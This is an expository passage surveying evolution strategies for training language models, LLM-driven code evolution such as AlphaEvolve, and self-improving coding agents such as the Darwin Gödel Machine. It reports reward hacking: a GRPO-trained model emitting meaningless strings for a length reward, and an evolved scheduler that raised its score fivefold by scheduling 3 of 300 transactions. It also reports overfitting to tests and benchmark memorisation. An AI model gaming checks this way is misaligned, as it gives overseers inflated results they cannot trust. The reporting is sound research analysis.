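Language models are a harder test, especially during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) attempted pretraining with a method called EGGROLL.

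They first had to deal with a hardware problem. Most of a network's parameters are in large matrices, and ordinary evolution strategies give each member of the population its own altered copy. A graphics processor then spends nearly all its time fetching numbers from memory, each of which it uses only once. EGGROLL avoids this with perturbations that have a simple structure:

1. For a matrix M with m rows and n columns, draw two random lists, a with m numbers and b with n.
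2. Define the perturbation E as their product, so the entry in row i and column j is aᵢ × bⱼ. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, this replaces 67 million random numbers with 16,384.
3. Run the network without ever building E. If u is the input to the layer, the output is uMᵀ + σ(u·b)aᵀ. The first part uses the same matrix for the whole population, so the processor can handle everyone in one batch. The second takes very little extra work.
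4. Score every member and share only the scores.
5. Add up all the perturbations, each weighted by its score, and move M in that direction.

Each perturbation has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. The sum of thousands of them isn't limited to rank one, so the update can still change M in any way. At large population sizes, EGGROLL trained models about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies, reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it. Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, its expected update approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters grows.

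They then pretrained a small language model from random parameters, with populations of up to 1,048,576. It reached 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better and pure guessing scores 8. A model trained by backpropagation reached 3.58, but the two runs differed in several ways:

| | EGGROLL | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Recurrent (reads one character at a time) | Transformer |
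| Size | 6 layers, width 256 | 6 layers, width 256 |
| Number format | 8-bit integers | 32-bit decimals |
| Text per update | 16 sequences | 16 sequences |
| Forward passes per update | 1,048,576 | 16 |
| Backward passes per update | None | 16 |
| Processor time | About 180 times as much | 1 |
| Bits per byte | 3.40 | 3.58 |

The two training runs therefore used very different amounts of computation. The baseline was also weak because it used the plainest form of gradient descent, whereas engineers normally train Transformers with optimisers such as AdamW. Neither model was good by ordinary standards, since common file-compression software compresses English text to about 3 bits per byte.

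The experiment does show that evolution strategies can pretrain a language model, and that they can use extra computation to get better results from the same text, which could be useful where data is scarce. The large population was essential, and a population of two did much worse. The model had about 4.9 million parameters, so by Dailey and colleagues' formula even a million perturbations leave more noise than signal. Keeping the same ratio of perturbations to parameters for a model with 7 billion parameters would take a population of about 1.5 billion. Pretraining may not need that ratio, but if it does, backpropagation needs far less computation.

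### Fine-tuning for reasoning

The gap between evolution and gradient descent is smaller for fine-tuning. Evolution is usually compared there with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model answers each question several times and backpropagation makes the better-than-average answers more likely.

Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points and GRPO by about 21, with the same number of test questions. But when Abdi, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on two of the same models, GRPO did better (*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, 2026). Hoy, Wang and Pan found little difference on a newer model (*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, 2026).

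| Countdown accuracy | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Hoy and colleagues | 75.1% | 74.5% |

GRPO's score on the first model varies from 14.8% to 56.4% depending on who ran it. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in software, settings or scoring may explain this. Whatever the reason, much of the large advantage that Qiu and colleagues reported probably comes from a weak GRPO baseline.

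Sarkar and colleagues instead compared EGGROLL with GRPO on Countdown using equal hardware and time. A 1.5-billion-parameter recurrent model reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on one processor, compared with 64 for GRPO, because GRPO's backpropagation needs memory for intermediate results. On five sets of maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter Transformer's average score rose from 28.0% before fine-tuning to 41.4%, both with EGGROLL and in a published reinforcement-learning run.

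Ba and colleagues gave GRPO and evolution strategies the same amount of computation, which is the most direct way to compare their efficiency. On four sets of competition maths problems, GRPO raised the accuracy of a model's first answer from 47.7% to 52.9%, and evolution strategies raised it to 49.9%. When the model had 32 attempts at each problem and only one had to be right, evolution strategies did slightly better, with 78.9% against 78.0% for GRPO. That advantage is useful where a user can check many answers and keep the correct one. GRPO tends to concentrate on answers that already work, while evolution strategies keep more variety.

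### Forgetting

Noise that does no harm on the task being trained could still damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and regularly retested it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy had nearly peaked after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. Abdi and colleagues attributed the forgetting to these large, widespread changes.

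Hoy and colleagues explained the movement as a random walk. In directions that don't affect the score, the parameters drift a distance of about

α × √(dT / N)

after T updates. For their 4-billion-parameter model, with α = 0.00075 and N = 30, this predicts about 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, while GRPO's total movement was only 1.84.

Whether this drift causes forgetting is less clear. Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in turn. With 300 updates per task, it got noticeably worse at the earlier tasks, but with 100 it stayed fairly stable. Even with 100 updates, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, whereas GRPO raised it slightly to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO.

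Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting to overfitting instead. Abdi and colleagues had trained on only 200 examples and checked one older ability. With larger training sets, Ba and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, but the models mostly kept their other skills. Resetting the smallest parameter changes, which made up most of the total, also left most of the improvement intact. So large drift doesn't necessarily cause forgetting, but small training sets and long runs are risky. Ba and colleagues also warn that evolution strategies may preserve abilities unevenly when a model learns one task after another.

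### Where evolution strategies have an advantage

Evolution's clearest advantage is on systems that backpropagation can't pass through, such as a network that calls a calculator or acts in a simulated market. Sarkar and colleagues trained a model to sell shares in a trading simulator and raised its average profit by about 155%. But they trained it on one fixed period of data for a single company, so this is not evidence that it would make money at other times.

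The same freedom applies to the choice of goal. Sarkar and colleagues rewarded a language model directly for getting at least one of four answers right, a score that depends on all four answers together. The model's answers became more varied over training, whereas when they rewarded single answers, it settled on one answer and repeated it.

Evolution strategies also suit long tasks that give a single reward at the end. Reinforcement learning usually explores by varying individual actions, so the noise in its gradient estimate grows with the number of actions. Evolution strategies instead vary the parameters once per attempt, so Salimans and colleagues expected them to do better on long tasks where early actions have lasting effects. They may also be less likely to produce models that earn high rewards in unintended ways. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, training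 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, sometimes led it to produce short strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a penalty for differing from the original model. Evolution strategies did not cause this even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues think this is because evolution strategies average rewards over many slightly different parameter settings, so a flaw that earns a high reward at only one exact setting scores badly.

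Finally, evolution strategies can train a network in the same low-precision number format it will use after training. An 8-bit parameter in Sarkar and colleagues' model has only 255 possible values, so gradient descent's tiny changes would usually round to zero. Their method moves a parameter by one whole step, and only when the combined scores favour a direction strongly enough. When they converted a finished 7-billion-parameter model to 8-bit integers, it could no longer solve any of the school maths problems in their test, but training with EGGROLL restored part of that ability.

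## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

A language model can be trained with evolution strategies, but it can also write the mutations in an evolutionary search. In code evolution, where the candidates are programs, the computer makes a new candidate by prompting the model to improve an existing one. Selection works much as it does in an ordinary genetic algorithm.

### Why the edits work

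A language model has learned from a great deal of human-written code, so its edits usually follow the programming language's grammar, refer to variables that exist and resemble something a programmer might have tried. It can also use a description of the task, comments in the code and error messages from earlier attempts, whereas a random mutation contains no information about what the program is for.

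A language model can also make many changes that depend on each other in a single edit. In an example from *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), one edit to a program that trains an image classifier increases the number of blocks in the network from three to six and switches to an optimiser that also keeps the parameters small. Blind mutation needed about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ tests to make five particular changes at once in a string of 1,000 bits. A language model may need only a few attempts if programmers have often made similar changes together.

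Using a language model to write mutations works because people have already had most of the ideas it needs. Evolution was appealing as a route to AGI partly because it needed no human ideas, and code evolution gives up that advantage in return for speed.

### From walking robots to mathematics

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues used a language model to mutate programs that build simulated walking robots. They trained the model on changes that programmers had saved in version-control software, so that it could propose similar changes to new programs. They stored the results in a MAP-Elites archive. Starting from a few hand-written programs, the search produced hundreds of thousands of programs that built working robots of a kind absent from the model's original training data.

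FunSearch (2023), by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applied the method to mathematics. A person wrote most of a program, and evolution improved one short function in it. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, with no three in a line (counting lines that wrap around the edges). FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) cite a success rate of only 4 runs in 140.

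AlphaEvolve, its successor, works on a larger scale:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Programs the model has to write | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Large, with better results from better models |
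| What the prompt contains | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, test results and background material |

### How AlphaEvolve works

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the fitness function. The starting program can be very crude, as long as it runs.
2. The computer draws a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
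3. It combines these programs and their scores with instructions to make a prompt. The user can add equations or research papers. A language model can also suggest extra instructions, which evolve in a separate database.
4. A language model writes the edit as a list of replacements, each giving the exact lines to find and the new lines to put there. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one that produced many ideas and a stronger one that occasionally produced better ones.
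5. The computer applies the edit and scores the new program in stages, with the easiest tests first.
6. The program and its scores go into the database, which combines MAP-Elites with islands.

Novikov and colleagues found that optimising programs for several scores often improved the one score they cared about. They suggest that programs that excel in different ways give the language model more varied examples.

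AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles 4×4 matrices with 49. A method that takes 47 existed before AlphaEvolve's, but it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1.

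The candidates in this search were programs that used gradient descent to look for multiplication methods, rather than the methods themselves. A program's fitness depended on the lowest number of multiplications it achieved and how often it achieved that number. It took 15 mutations to turn a standard program into the successful one. Among other things, the mutations changed the optimiser, added random noise and introduced a penalty that pulled the numbers towards whole numbers and halves. Evolution therefore improved a gradient-based search that people had already designed.

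Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

At Google, AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. Each available machine gets a score,

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c),

and the job goes to a machine with a high one. Here c and m are the fractions of the machine's free processing capacity and free memory that the job would use. The last two terms add up to least when c and m are equal, so the rule tends to avoid filling a machine's memory while its processors stand idle. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

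Another evolved rule decides how to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks during Gemini's training. The multiplications ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had written, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Finding the rule took days, compared with months for engineers.

AlphaEvolve's developers tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time and comparing results for the same amount of computation. Removing evolution, so that the model always received the original program, worsened results on both matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Removing the background information from the prompt also worsened results on both. Using only a small model, dropping the evolved instructions, and letting evolution change only the error function each worsened results on matrix multiplication.

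These experiments are good evidence that building on earlier programs helped on those two problems. They do not show that AlphaEvolve needed its elaborate database, because removing evolution also removed every simpler way of reusing a good program.

By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had many more uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error, a DNA-sequencing model that led to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, and doubled training speed for one of the largest models at Klarna, a payment company. Google also uses it regularly to design its AI chips. In each case, people had something specific to improve and a way to measure it. The list doesn't show how well a simpler search would have done.

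### How few attempts can it take?

Sakana AI designed the open-source system ShinkaEvolve to get good results from fewer attempts. A common test is to fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports that ShinkaEvolve's original run took 150 generations and cost about $12. The run's total of 2.63598 was slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. By contrast, Xing and colleagues report that another system, ThetaEvolve, processed 204,800 candidates in one run.

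Some of this efficiency came from the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for this task suggests mixing circles of different sizes, putting larger ones near the centre and using a standard optimisation library. Gideoni and colleagues ran the system three times with these hints and three times with almost none. It reached the same total in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of the other three.

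### Twenty dollars per problem

Gideoni and colleagues then tested whether ShinkaEvolve's search did better than two much simpler methods. Independent sampling asks the model to solve the problem from scratch many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, whatever their scores, and asks for another batch.

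Each method had $20 for each of nine mathematical problems, with the same family of models and the same brief prompts:

| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
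| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
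| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have changed some of these results. AlphaEvolve's figures are only for reference, since it probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. Its lead on the sphere problem suggests that budget and guidance can matter a great deal.

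How people stated the problem sometimes mattered more than which search method they chose. On the uncertainty inequality, every method had improved the previous best of 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem by hand so that it was easier to optimise and allowed a wider class of functions. All three methods they tested then reached 0.3482, which is about twenty times as large an improvement on 0.3523.

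Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per problem. In another test, ShinkaEvolve and other methods designed ways to combine several calls to a language model to answer competition maths questions. On new questions, all the designs did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The search had scored designs on about a hundred questions, which made the scores so noisy that it mostly selected designs that had scored well by luck.

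### Paying by the token

Other studies often give each method the same number of proposals, which are programs the model writes. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favours evolution. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and longer prompts take more computation. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run, whereas a prompt for independent sampling needs only the task description. In the paper's data, an evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent one used 4,000 to 6,000.

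They replayed the logs of 600 runs, forty for each combination of five tasks and three evolutionary systems. These systems were OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and two that adapt their search as they go, EvoX and AdaEvolve. The replay compared the best scores with those from up to 8,000 independent attempts per task. Each entry below is evolution's score divided by that of independent sampling, across the three systems:

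| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast (sending data to many places cheaply) | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM (scheduling the work of language models) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal token cost, evolution's advantage over sampling was 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system, including one where sampling was slightly ahead. Evolution won by 23% to 28% on the other three, which all used the Heilbronn task of placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

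Counting tokens explains only part of this. On the 12 combinations with small margins, evolution was ahead by no more than 6% even with equal numbers of proposals. Small margins can still matter. In circle packing, a total of about 2.53 is only 4% below the record of about 2.636, and the best systems now differ by far less than 0.001.

Oved and colleagues consider their margins lower bounds because the comparison had to stop when the independent attempts ran out, after using only about a fifth of evolution's recorded work. The last doubling of independent attempts had added nothing in circle packing and less than 4% on any other task, while evolution was still improving.

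The choice of language model also matters. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on the two geometry tasks, gave a similar split, with margins of 17% to 26% on Heilbronn and 1% to 7% on circle packing. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three tasks, evolution won by an average of 30%, compared with about 2% for GPT-5 mini on the same tasks. On Cloudcast, the margin rose to between 53% and 59%.

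### The schedule that left out 297 transactions

When Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs for transaction scheduling, they found that AdaEvolve's best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Evolution had seemed to have a huge advantage on this task because that program scored five times as high as independent sampling.

The task was to order three batches of 100 transactions so that they finished as quickly as possible. A program's score was a million divided by one more than the total time. The validity check made sure that no transaction appeared twice in a schedule, but it didn't check that every transaction appeared. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, describe what the best programs did:

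| System | Transactions scheduled | Total time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 | 46 | 21,277 |

Once a program like this appears, selection spreads it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same trick. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and counted only those that scheduled everything, AdaEvolve's advantage fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

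Only 3 of 120 runs ended with a program that failed this check, so someone doing one or two runs would probably have missed the flaw, while someone doing forty and publishing the best result could easily have published the exploit. An easy remedy is to record how much of the task each candidate completes, along with its score.

### More runs or longer runs?

*Evolution or Illusion?* also examines whether to spend a fixed number of proposals on more runs or longer ones. The best split depended on both the system and the task. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps, although their scores were almost equal. On Cloudcast, EvoX ranked last when each system had one run and first when each had forty, so someone comparing single runs could choose the wrong system.

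Xing and colleagues studied the same trade-off within one run. In each generation, their search produces a chosen number of children by editing the best program so far. If it uses all its model calls in one generation, it becomes simple sampling. They scaled scores so that 1 was the best published result, and gave each search 128 calls to an 8-billion-parameter model. Using several generations instead of one raised the score by up to 0.12 on circle packing and 0.10 on a problem about spacing points evenly.

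With 512 calls, the benefit on the spacing problem shrank to 0.016 for that model, whose score was already close to the maximum, but was still 0.115 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Results on circle packing were generally better with more generations and fewer children in each, while the spacing problem needed a balance between the two. Xing and colleagues suggest that the model seldom proposed the right general approach to the spacing problem, so the search first needed many attempts to find it and then several generations to refine it.

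Runs with identical settings can end very differently, because some get stuck early. Xing and colleagues therefore ran ten searches side by side and used a bandit algorithm to choose which one got the next model call. Such an algorithm divides calls between the searches that seem best so far and others that might turn out better. The average score was about 0.90, compared with about 0.80 for the best island-based system for each model and task, an increase of 12.3%. About four-fifths of that gain came from the weakest of the three models, and the 12.3% figure uses whichever of three bandit algorithms did best in each case.

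### What changes during a run?

A score can rise without evolution finding new algorithms. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed every edit that four systems made in 121 runs of 100 steps each on mathematical and programming-contest problems.

The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits that added an outside software library or changed the program's overall structure were more likely to raise the score, but much less common. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five steps before. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

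Most attempts also contributed nothing to the final program. The line of descent from the starting program to the best one was usually six steps long on mathematical problems and four on programming-contest problems. In Avida, where mutation was random, one population took 111 steps to evolve its hardest logic function. A language model can make much larger changes in each step, so these searches build on earlier changes less than their length suggests.

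Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from better numbers. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose which values to try next. With only 24 tests per program, 13 of the 15 programs matched or beat the final result of the whole evolutionary run. On such problems, it may be more efficient to use evolution to find a good structure and then tune the numbers with a standard optimiser.

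*Relay, Don't Route* (2026) finds that most of the improvement, and most of the breakthroughs, come early in a run. But early gains can be misleading if the search has adapted to its tests. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems.

### Is an archive necessary?

Some of the disagreement about code evolution is about additional components such as archives, islands and crossover. A search without these is still evolutionary if it keeps the best program and edits it again.

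Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a search in which a language model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far in each round. The best edit replaces its parent if it scores at least as high. On circle packing, this clearly beat repeated sampling, in which every edit is made to the original program, and its total of 2.635983085 was slightly above the best in any earlier paper. It also improved AlphaEvolve's result on the minimum-overlap problem from 0.380923 to 0.380898. On sums and differences of sets, it did no better than repeated sampling.

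On the minimum-overlap problem, Beck and colleagues then added other mechanisms one by one: keeping several top programs, choosing deliberately varied ones, showing the model more than one at a time, and evolving separate subpopulations. Each one made the score worse.

However, the simple method needs many attempts. Its best circle packing took 14 rounds of 512 edits, or 7,168 edits, compared with 150 generations for ShinkaEvolve. The two used different models and prompts, so we can't tell how many attempts ShinkaEvolve's extra components saved. Beck and colleagues also didn't try to minimize the number of attempts, and their run took less than five hours on eight processors.

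*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison of 30 ways of organising the search, with more than 3.1 million attempts across 12 combinations of model and problem. None was reliably better than always editing the best program, and the complete OpenEvolve system ranked lowest.

Some additions helped in particular cases. For example, occasionally choosing an earlier program at random as the parent improved two models' results on Heilbronn triangles but lowered scores elsewhere. Nobody could predict which method would suit a new problem, so Gupta and colleagues started several and dropped the weaker ones as the runs progressed. This raised the average score from 84.35% to 85.75% for the same number of attempts.

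### Which tasks reward cumulative search?

A simple calculation shows why evolution helps much more on some tasks than on others. Suppose that a good program needs five improvements and that the model has a one in ten chance of getting each one right. An independent attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of getting all five right. A search that keeps every improvement needs about 50 edits. Even if each edit takes six times as much compute as an independent attempt, the search uses only as much compute as 300 independent attempts.

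If the model has a nine in ten chance of getting each improvement right, more than half of the independent attempts succeed, so evolution mostly adds computation.

Heilbronn triangles seem to resemble the first case, since editing a good arrangement keeps improving it. The systems tasks resembled the second case for GPT-5 mini, but less so for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution also helped with writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method made 64 proposals per run. Evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts. However, evolution probably used more tokens for the same number of proposals.

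Evolution also fails if the model can't produce a first valid solution, because selection then has nothing to build on. When Xing and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B on Heilbronn triangles, two of the island-based systems never produced a valid arrangement in 512 calls.

Cumulative search is therefore most useful when the model can often make a small improvement but rarely write the whole solution, and when the fitness function detects each improvement. Producing a program with general intelligence would presumably take a very long series of improvements, so cumulative search should have a large advantage there, provided that someone can write a fitness function that rewards each one.

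## Can the breeding loop improve itself?

A language model can write better edits than blind mutation, but people still write the program that prompts the model and shows it the test results. If the search could improve that program too, each success might make the next one easier. Suppose a search needs 100 improvements and each edit has a 1% chance of being one, so the search takes about 10,000 edits. If every improvement also made later edits 5% more likely to succeed, the total would fall to about 2,100. However, improvements usually become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If this added difficulty meant that each improvement took 5% more edits to find than the last, it would cancel the gain, and the search would still take about 10,000 edits.

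### Changing only what can be proved better

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program works on its task while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about its surroundings, and its utility, which is an exact measure of success such as total future reward. The program carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

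utility of switching now > utility of carrying on unchanged.

If the machine carries on unchanged, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite. A proof that rewriting now is better than carrying on therefore also shows that waiting would not be better, so the machine can't get stuck on a local optimum in the way that a genetic algorithm can.

The machine might easily prove that some rewrites are worthwhile, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine it uses constantly. But for most changes to an AI system, nobody knows how to write such a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a programming agent. The tool may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the task and how the language model was trained.

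Schmidhuber also points out that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements because it can't prove that they help. The search for proofs can be extremely slow. His initial method runs programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the running time. If the programming language has 32 instructions, a particular 20-instruction program gets about 1/10³⁰ of it.

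### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. The candidates in their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) are coding agents, each consisting of a language model and a program that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The loop works as follows:

1. **Choose a parent.** The computer draws an agent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
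2. **Propose a change.** A language model reads the parent's code and a log of its work on one task, then suggests a general improvement.
3. **Edit.** The parent receives the suggestion as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test in stages.** On SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software projects, the child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the best two agents attempts another 140.
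5. **Archive.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a later version of the system, give a formula for a similar way of choosing parents. Each agent's chance is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is its score, m is the average of the three best scores, and n is the number of its working children. Suppose m is 50%. An agent that scores 50% and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05, while an agent that scores 40% and has none gets 0.27. The weaker agent is therefore over five times as likely to become the next parent.

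The DGM ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. On SWE-bench this took about two weeks and raised the best score from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model that attempted the tasks stayed the same throughout each run, so the improvement came from the program around it. For instance, the agents gained an editing tool that could replace specific text instead of a whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best.

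Zhang and colleagues removed two parts of the system in turn. In one version, the original agent made all the edits, so better agents couldn't become better editors. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other version had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so one bad edit held back the agents that came after it. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks. As in Avida, the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included some that scored worse than their parents.

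The improvements also helped in settings that the search had not used:

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself (third row), so many of its improvements must have been general. This result is especially useful because the model that proposed changes on SWE-bench could see the hidden tests for the task it was examining, and its edits might have suited only those tests.

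### Where the benchmark stands now

The DGM's SWE-bench scores are now mainly of historical interest. They come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%, and OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting results. Every leading model OpenAI tested could recall details of some tasks or their human-written solutions. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In June, Anthropic reported a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to Agentpedia.

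Memorised solutions probably don't explain most of the DGM's gain, since the original and evolved agents used the same model. But newer models have raised the score much more than the DGM's edits did, though some of that rise may come from memorisation.

### Which agents make good parents?

The DGM assumes that an agent which solves more programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system instead judges an agent by the results of its whole family:

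family score = tasks solved by the agent and all its descendants ÷ tasks they attempted.

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 40 of 120. Agent B solves 24 of 60, and its descendants solve 66 of 120. Counting each agent together with its descendants, B's family has solved 50% of its tasks and A's has solved 39%, so B is more likely to be the next parent even though A scored higher itself. The choice is still partly random, especially for families with few results.

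Wang and colleagues checked how well each measure predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. The family score had a correlation of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with 0.29 and 0.38 for the DGM's measure. They left the branch with the best descendant out of the family score so that the score wouldn't include the result it was supposed to predict.

They also proved that if a system knew exactly how good each agent's descendants would turn out to be, it could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. This result assumes that tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and only the final agent matters. In practice the system has to estimate how good the descendants will be from those it has already tested, and a new agent has no descendants yet.

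On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the DGM 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The difference in computation was clearer, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231 for the same number of tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives an agent one task at a time, so it can stop testing a weak agent early, and it doesn't wait for one test to finish before starting another. A third system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, got stuck less than halfway through because its prompts had grown too long for the language model.

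Wang and colleagues then ran a larger search with 8,000 tests, starting from a better agent. The score across all 500 tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. A leading human-designed agent scored 39.6% on those tasks with the same language model.

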